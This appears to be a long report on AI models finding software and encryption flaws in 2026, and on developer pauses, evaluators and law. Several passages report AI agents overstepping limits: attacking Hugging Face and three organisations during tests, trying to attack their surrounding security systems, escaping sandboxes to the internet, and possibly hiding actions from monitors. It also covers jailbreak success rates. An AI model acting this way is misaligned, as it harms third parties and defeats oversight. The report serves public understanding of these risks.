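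Agencies need that help because the number of flaws is becoming unmanageable. Microsoft alone had released more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, after averaging about 100 a month in 2025. NIST, which adds details such as severity to public records of flaws, no longer tries to do so for every flaw. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are using and flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses.

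Power stations and water systems are harder to defend because their operators often must wait for a planned shutdown to update equipment. The industrial security company Dragos gave an OpenAI model access to a mock power plant with almost no instructions. The model found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the settings of protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. An attacker could have used the flaws to read the logic that trips the circuit breakers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

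### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected companies search their own software with Mythos Preview before the public could use models that capable. In the project's first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

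Partners can fix their own code, so they probably get better results than open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software as of 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Maintainers had received 5,087 findings, including 3,225 that had not been through this review. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, while others had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

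Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. He checked 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). His experience shows that a model can create a lot of work for the people it is meant to help. It does not necessarily contradict the 94% figure, which covers only findings that experts had reviewed.

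Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since they would have helped attackers. Its public ledger now partly solves this problem by listing a hash (a short number computed from the full description) for each finding. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the text.

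In November Garrity found that the ledger's 7,349 entries included 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and that only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's count of 629 fixes is higher, perhaps because the ledger lags behind. By either count, the project has found far more flaws than it has gotten fixed.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security workers models with fewer restrictions. GPT-6 Cyber is available only to selected customers in the programme's highest tier, Daybreak Red. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers. The subsidy could help agencies that cannot afford a large security team, although they will still need people to test and install fixes.

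Max Justicz, a hobbyist in the less permissive tier, asked a model to look for flaws in code where he had once found a bug. Within two hours, it found one that could have let hackers take over Ubuntu servers, and the maintainers fixed it. He told Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, that he had joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Stricter checks would keep out more criminals, but they would also slow down people like him. Attackers, meanwhile, can use open-weight models without permission.

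### Why encryption is harder to repair

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library of encryption code used on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker imitate a bank's website perfectly. The maintainers could fix it with an update because the signature scheme itself was sound, whereas replacing a broken scheme would have taken years.

Even replacing a few bad keys can be slow. In October 2026 a researcher showed that eMudhra, an Indian company whose signatures vouch for the identity of websites, had generated eight secret keys incorrectly. One of them was the number 4 instead of a random number more than a hundred digits long. Anyone could have worked out the keys since April 2025 and used some of them to impersonate any website. Chrome blocked them within two hours of the report and Mozilla within three, but Hackaday expected other programs to take far longer. If a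 whole signature scheme broke, browsers could not respond this way, because blocking every key that relied on it might cut people off from much of the web.

Patching a software flaw stops later intruders from using it, but switching to a new encryption scheme does not protect traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded. The victim's security team could not have detected the recording, because the eavesdropper never had to enter the victim's network.

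The cost of an attack limits this damage. Modern connections use a new key each time, so an eavesdropper may have to break each recorded conversation separately. At a million dollars per conversation, a spy agency will choose only a few, but at ten dollars it can read the whole archive.

### Publish, warn governments or keep quiet

Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. If a patch comes sooner, they wait about 45 days after its release so that users can install it. Glasswing began with tighter secrecy because partners had asked for confidentiality agreements. Anthropic later loosened the agreements so that partners could share important findings, according to Tech Brew.

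AI models make flaws harder to keep secret because other people can find the same ones. In the summer of 2026, Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Wiz found it independently, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Maintainers and several companies spent two months preparing a coordinated fix, but the details leaked before the agreed date and PHP had to release its fix early. Another flaw, Java4Shell, leaked a month later. The OpenSSH team has also seen researchers independently rediscover flaws that AI tools had found, and now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up.

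The case for withholding a flaw weakens as others become more likely to find it. If they have a 5% chance of finding it each month, there is a 46% chance that they will have found it within a year. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the chance over a year rises to 93%.

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether its agencies may keep a flaw secret. When an agency finds or buys a flaw that is not publicly known, officials from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments weigh its value for spying against the harm it could do if others found it. The rules published in 2017 favour telling the maker but allow exceptions, which officials review every year. The government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept secret.

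The WannaCry attack of 2017 is the best-known example of the danger of keeping software flaws secret. The NSA had found the flaw it used and developed an exploit, which somebody stole. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, and WannaCry's makers used it a month later. AI companies could suffer similar thefts. Anthropic alone has reported more than 4,400 findings for which it knows of no patch, and a thief who copied the descriptions would save months of searching. A company can publish hashes of its findings without exposing the details, but it still has to store those details.

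The rules for US agencies do not bind companies, so a company that discovers a weakness in encryption can decide whom to tell. Publishing lets outside experts check the result and lets every user respond. It is clearly the best choice for a harmless result, such as Anthropic's attack on seven-round AES, but publishing a practical attack on a widely used scheme would give criminals the method years before most organisations could switch to another scheme.

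Warning governments first about a weakness gives them time to protect their most sensitive networks. But intelligence agencies could also use the weakness to read other people's messages, and countries that weren't warned would remain exposed without knowing it. A company could instead name the affected encryption scheme and keep the method secret. Organisations would then know what to replace first, but attackers could use their own models to search that scheme for the weakness.

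Partial disclosure also encourages rumours, which can affect share prices. Metz reports that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the November rumours about 2048-bit RSA, which Elon Musk had repeated on social media, before the company published its lattice results. A person who knew the real result could have profited by selling before publication. A company may also gain from a rumour that it can break the world's encryption, which creates an awkward incentive. Anthropic corrected this rumour, but a company with an undisclosed finding could find it hard to deny a false rumour without revealing what it had found.

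### The long run and the transition

Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, and a founder of CIRG, expects AI to strengthen cryptography in the end. He told Metz that people have always tested encryption by attacking it, and that AI makes this easier and will help them design better schemes. Other experts told Metz that AI also speeds up the repair of weaknesses, which offsets the help it gives attackers. Likewise, if software developers can find nearly every flaw before they release a program, attackers will have few left to exploit.

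Anthropic shares this hope but warns about the "interim period" in which people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly. The two views are compatible, since the warning concerns only the transition, but they lead to different priorities. Someone confident in the long-run outcome will want defenders to have better models as soon as possible, while someone worried about the transition will want time to install patches before attackers get the same models.

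Firefox gives some idea of how long the transition might last. Its developers had already used several generations of AI models to fix hundreds of flaws when GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more that Mozilla rated high severity. Each better model may therefore start a new round of discovery and repair, even in a program that experts have examined closely. These rounds may be short for Firefox, because Mozilla can send a fix to most users within days, but a waterworks controller that can't be updated stays exposed until someone replaces it.

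## Limits that AI developers set

AI developers can give defenders more time by restricting who uses their strongest models, or by waiting before they train the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic did both in 2026. They wrote their own rules and mostly judged their own compliance. OpenAI's thresholds for hacking ability do not mention attacks on encryption schemes.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

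OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on models that could cause severe harm, has two levels for hacking ability. A model is "High" if it can develop working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as "Critical" if it can, without human intervention, find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model is also "Critical" if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

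OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. It said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model.

A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed the need for safeguards during development. The agents were taking an internal test, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

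The definition of Critical leaves a lot to judgement. It does not specify how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI's main evidence was Astra's attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular's outside tests included no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used either point to keep Astra at High, so it applied the threshold cautiously. But in the same announcement it concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and it began releasing the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

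A company that designs both the safety training and the tests can also miss problems. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. The test gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. But Astra attacked forbidden targets in AISI's simulation. Neither OpenAI nor AISI let safeguards block the models, so safeguards do not explain the difference. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about without becoming equally careful in other situations.

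### Anthropic's and Google's policies

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set one threshold at a model that could make high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper. A model could meet this threshold without finding any zero-days, for example by running hundreds of break-ins that use leaked passwords. The threshold fits the attacks of 2026 better than OpenAI's definition does, but it is harder to test because nobody knows exactly what an attack costs with or without the model.

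Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for hacking. It listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, and the company decided how to handle particular models as they appeared. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says the company was not slowing development broadly. It also says Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low", citing the recent security incidents.

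Deciding case by case lets a company respond to dangers it did not foresee when it wrote its policy, but it also makes the company's decisions hard to check. An outsider can ask whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, but there is no comparable definition for judging whether Anthropic should have held back Model 2. Keeping a model internal also leaves some danger, since employees and agents may still use it and a thief could steal it.

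### Public and restricted versions

On 7 April Anthropic published a report on Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Only the partners in Project Glasswing got access, as *The Deferral Trap* describes. Seven weeks later the company announced that its safeguards had improved enough for it to publicly release models with similar hacking abilities within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).

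In June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had classifiers that blocked answers in high-risk areas such as hacking. Mythos 5, for organisations that it had vetted, lacked some of those classifiers. Before the release, the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards. Quartz reported that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request.

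On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either version, and Anthropic disabled both for all users. The government did not explain its specific concern in its letter. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*, Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help hackers. This is consistent with the earlier tests, because a trick that works only on certain requests can still help someone write an exploit. Without details, outsiders cannot judge how serious the weakness was.

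The shutdown also took the models away from people defending networks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported widespread frustration in the security industry, just as Anthropic was hoping to give more businesses access.

### Refusals, classifiers and their mistakes

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests. Separate classifiers check for signs of an attack, and some examine the model's internal activity as well as its words. Staff also look for misuse afterwards and act against the people responsible. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that seem risky. It also monitors those accounts across conversations, because an attacker can split a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces, as GTG-1002 did with Claude Code in 2025.

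In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore complied about a fifth as often, but a persistent attacker could still get an answer. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's figure covers only the model's refusals. It does not show how often an attacker would get past all the protections, because the classifiers might catch someone whom the model failed to refuse.

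Safeguards also block legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for defenders. They can interrupt work unrelated to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but when a customer's own software uses the model, the task stops.

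OpenAI's announcement did not say how often this happens. Even a very low error rate can disrupt agents. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless step in a thousand, an agent that takes 500 steps has about a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once.

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose attackers send 100 of every million requests, and a classifier catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag 99 requests from attackers and 9,999 from honest users. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest requests, it would still flag about ten of them for every request it caught from an attacker.

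Security requests are especially hard to screen because an honest tester and a criminal may send exactly the same one. A classifier cannot determine from the wording alone who owns the target server, so developers also vet customers and give approved ones fewer restrictions.

### The pauses of summer and autumn

A developer can pause a model's training, its use inside the company or its release. Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outgrew its safety measures. Anthropic removed that requirement in February 2026, as Firstpost reported, and the new policy allows more flexible responses. One executive argued that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

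Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and cyber evaluations that summer after its models broke into three organisations during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had already paused certain training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes that pause to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand its monitoring. A large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, stayed on hold until 28 August.

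Some people in the industry credited an open letter with these pauses. In the letter, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies had just had serious incidents, so it is hard to tell how much difference the letter made.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. During the pause it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown flaws and badly configured services to leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said none of the routes to the internet was trivial to exploit without its monitors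 noticing, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but didn't announce this until 23 October. For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements could have believed that the pause was still in force.

The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, described what they had found in a trial review of the company earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its products' safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

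OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks. OpenAI continued work on its successors, and by 1 December AISI had published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's delay of its next model

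On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. The aim was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

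Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Customers can still use its existing models.

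Reports differ on whether the delay extends beyond training. Eadicicco wrote in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, described only a training delay, as did Mathur.

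| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face attack and possible Critical rating | Certain frontier training | Two weeks, longer for some large runs |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins by its models during tests | Some training and cyber tests | Temporary |
| OpenAI, September | Research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
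| Anthropic, November | No incident, but a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |

Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind. If a company has a three-month lead, a six-week delay uses up half of it. But a company can keep improving its methods and data while it waits, so its next model may be delayed by less than six weeks. A full six-week delay is more likely if the company moves staff off that work.

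Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards rules that he wants lawmakers to impose on all frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he describes them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore extend the delay or end it early without breaking a promise.

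The company dropped its pledge in February but still waited in November, so a company can pause without a formal promise. A promise would still matter if the company stood to lose a lot by waiting. Without one, a company is most likely to go ahead when a competitor is about to overtake it, which is the situation the old pledge was meant for.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with a team from METR. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about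 customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* also describes a tier between the two, whose members can publish without permission but see less than METR does.

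CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions a common worry that developers influence independent reviews by controlling what evaluators can see and publish. Employee-level access addresses this worry. It could also make pauses in training easier to check, because an evaluator inside the company could find out whether training had stopped and report when it started again.

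Anthropic has given six independent researchers employee-level access, and compares this to the way bank supervisors place examiners in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs answered that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Krell expects the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the access as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

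Krell is right about the numbers, but a more serious weakness in the comparison is that bank examiners act for a regulator that can order a bank to stop, while METR can only publish what it finds. METR also works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to maintain internal controls, work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and have a board committee oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

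The Accord extends to several competitors a practice that Anthropic had already promised, which weakens the excuse that careful companies lose out to careless ones. But a pledge to work with an outside evaluator can mean very different things. A company could keep it by giving a reviewer two weeks with a finished model and the right to publish only what the company approves, or by giving six people desks and laptops and letting them publish freely.

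All six signatories are American companies. DeepSeek did not sign, and the FBI found its Flash models in attackers' ARTEX installations more often than any other models. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier on hacking tests, so restrictions by the six companies delay attackers' access to new abilities rather than prevent it.

### Discoveries about encryption

OpenAI's definition of Critical covers exploits and attacks on systems. If a model found a fast way for ordinary computers to solve the elliptic-curve problem, that alone would not meet the definition, because the model would not have found a flaw in any program or attacked anyone. It would probably meet the definition only if it could also use the method in a complete attack on a hardened target. Google's 2025 threshold might cover the discovery, since a fast way to forge signatures would lower the cost of many attacks,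 but only if Google thought to test for it.

The other safeguards are also poorly suited to this kind of discovery. A mathematician studying elliptic curves and a spy trying to break the encryption based on them may ask a model the same questions. A classifier that blocked those questions would hinder the cryptographers whom NIST has asked to re-examine encryption with the help of AI. Withholding the model would not contain a method it has already found.

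Who learns of the result and how securely the company stores it matter more in these cases. Companies have decided this case by case. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack before publishing it, while the findings behind the NSA's warning are still secret.

A threshold for such discoveries could depend on how much computation an attack needs. For example, a developer might have to restrict access to a result and warn the authorities if a model made key recovery on a widely used scheme feasible for a government. A method that broke a 256-bit elliptic curve in 2^85 steps would meet this threshold, but Anthropic's attacks on seven-round AES and on lattices would not.

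## Limits set by law and by agreement between governments

No treaty in force limits how well an AI model may hack or what it may discover about encryption. Existing international rules cover what states do to each other's networks, what counts as a computer crime and which hacking tools companies may sell abroad. Governments wrote nearly all of them before AI agents could carry out an attack. The European Union and some American states have AI laws that apply to hacking, and in late 2026 the United States, China and Britain were discussing wider arrangements.

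### Rules for states and criminals

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. For example, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let anyone use its territory for attacks. The General Assembly called on all its members to follow the norms, but they are voluntary and do not forbid spying. GTG-1002 wanted to copy data, so its campaign probably broke none of the norms, even if the Chinese state sponsored it.

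If an AI developer's agents attack a foreign network by accident, the word "knowingly" means that the developer's government does not breach the norm until it learns of the attack. That can take time, as it did with Hugging Face. Under another norm, states should encourage the reporting of flaws and share remedies, but the norm sets no deadline and does not specify whom to tell. It does not clearly forbid the NSA's decision to tell Britain about the newly discovered weakness in current encryption and give the public only general advice.

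About 80 countries have joined the Budapest Convention of 2001, but Russia and China have not. The convention requires members to criminalise breaking into computers, intercepting data and supplying tools for these crimes, though it exempts tools meant for authorised testing. Police in member countries can reach each other at any hour through a network of contact points.

The convention covers a person who attacks a tax agency with ARTEX, the free attack software. It applies poorly to runaway agents because its offences require intent. A company can be liable if poor supervision let someone working for it commit an offence for its benefit, but the offender must be human. If no employee meant the agents to break in, prosecutors may have no crime to charge, although the victim could still sue.

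Russia pushed for a wider treaty, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia and Britain, but not the United States. It takes effect after 40 states ratify it, and would help investigators get evidence from countries outside the Budapest Convention. Human rights groups object that governments could also use it to demand data about dissidents, and security researchers wanted clearer protection for good-faith testing.

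Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with companies that sell spyware, exploits and hacking services. In a voluntary code of practice from April 2025, governments promise to control exports of these tools and supervise their own use of them. This approach depends on a seller whom a government can license or refuse to pay, and ARTEX has no such seller.

### Export controls on encryption

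For most of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. Software was easy to export only if its keys were short, so Netscape made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student took eight days to find the right one, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

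The controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products, but people abroad could still get it. Companies in other countries sold their own, and American software makers complained of losing business to them. When the government investigated Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his encryption program PGP, MIT Press published its source code as a book, which anyone could legally take abroad and scan. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued in court that source code was speech, and a federal appeals panel agreed in 1999. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of mass-market encryption with keys of any length, after a review.

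In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the 512-bit RSA keys that export rules once required, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. Factoring one of these keys cost about $100 in rented computing. A rule that weakens products can therefore remain dangerous long after the government repeals it, because old software keeps the weakness.

### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

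Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries, including Russia but not China, coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 they added "intrusion software" to these controls, defined as software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections to take data or change how a program runs. Campaigners had found European spyware in the hands of repressive governments, and members wanted to stop such sales.

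The text controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology, including know-how, for developing it, but not the software itself. A researcher who reports a serious flaw often has to explain how to exploit it, and that explanation can count as such know-how. In 2015 the United States proposed requiring a licence to send this know-how to any country except Canada, and said it would normally refuse licences for products that used zero-days. Under that rule, an engineer in California might have needed permission to discuss a flaw with a colleague in Germany, even while attackers were exploiting it.

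The US government received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and never adopted the proposal. HP withdrew that year from a hacking contest in Tokyo because complying with other members' rules was too complicated. Researchers at the contest win prizes for exploits, which they then hand to the makers of the affected products.

In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the control on software to products for commanding and controlling intrusion software, and exempted ordinary software updates. Under the new text, whether the control applies depends on why people share an exploit as well as what it does. That works for an email between two companies, but it is hard to apply to an AI model, because the same model may help both defenders and criminals.

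The rules barely apply to today's models. They cover software "specially designed" for intrusion, which excludes general-purpose models. They also exempt software that its makers have published without restrictions, including open-weight models and ARTEX. In January 2025 the US government announced a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. That rule would also have exempted open-weight models.

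### Laws on AI models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed an official code of practice that explains these duties and lists large-scale cyberattacks among the risks to assess.

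These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order changes to the model, restrict it or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Several of the 2026 incidents happened in a gap in the act's coverage. The act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. It also exempts military and national security uses.

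California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety policy and to report critical incidents to the state. A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight counts as a catastrophic risk if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

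| Law | Training that brings a model under it | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | More than 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California | More than 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | 72 hours |

California's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2024 that would have required a yearly outside audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The present law instead requires developers to disclose publicly how they use outside assessors, so a company may barely use them as long as it says so. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which makes their future uncertain.

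None of these laws clearly covers a discovery about encryption. Such a discovery would not count as an incident, so the developer could keep it secret without missing any of the deadlines.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held an AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

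Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That discussion could lead to common rules, whereas exchanging practices commits nobody to using them.

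The next round was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. If it took place, it produced no widely reported agreement.

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A warning also depends on the developer. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry, the US government could warn the Chinese government only after the company had noticed the break-in and reported it.

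Hotlines of this kind can still be useful. The United States and Russia set one up for cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. An AI channel could let a government say that an attack was an accident. The other side would need a reason to believe this, such as the agents' logs, which the company might not want to give to a foreign state.

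Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

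No written statement from the talks between Trump and Xi includes their agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments put in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would check compliance or which operations count as major. Cyber operations are the hardest case for such an agreement, because a person who approves a target may have no part in the thousands of decisions an AI agent makes later that day.

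In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama made an unverified promise that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The security company FireEye recorded fewer intrusions by Chinese groups. The agreement may have changed behaviour for a while, but this is hard to prove because the decline had started in 2014. By 2018 a senior NSA official was accusing China of breaking the agreement.

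Trade disputes could also hurt the AI talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted the use of advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The US-China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Britain's compact and the employees' letter

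Britain leads the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public and be kept from "bad actors". AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

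Of the four aims, independent checks would add the most to what already exists, because a government can sign up to the other three without anyone finding out whether it keeps to them. AISI could do some of the checking. Its yearly budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets around $10 million, according to the Associated Press.

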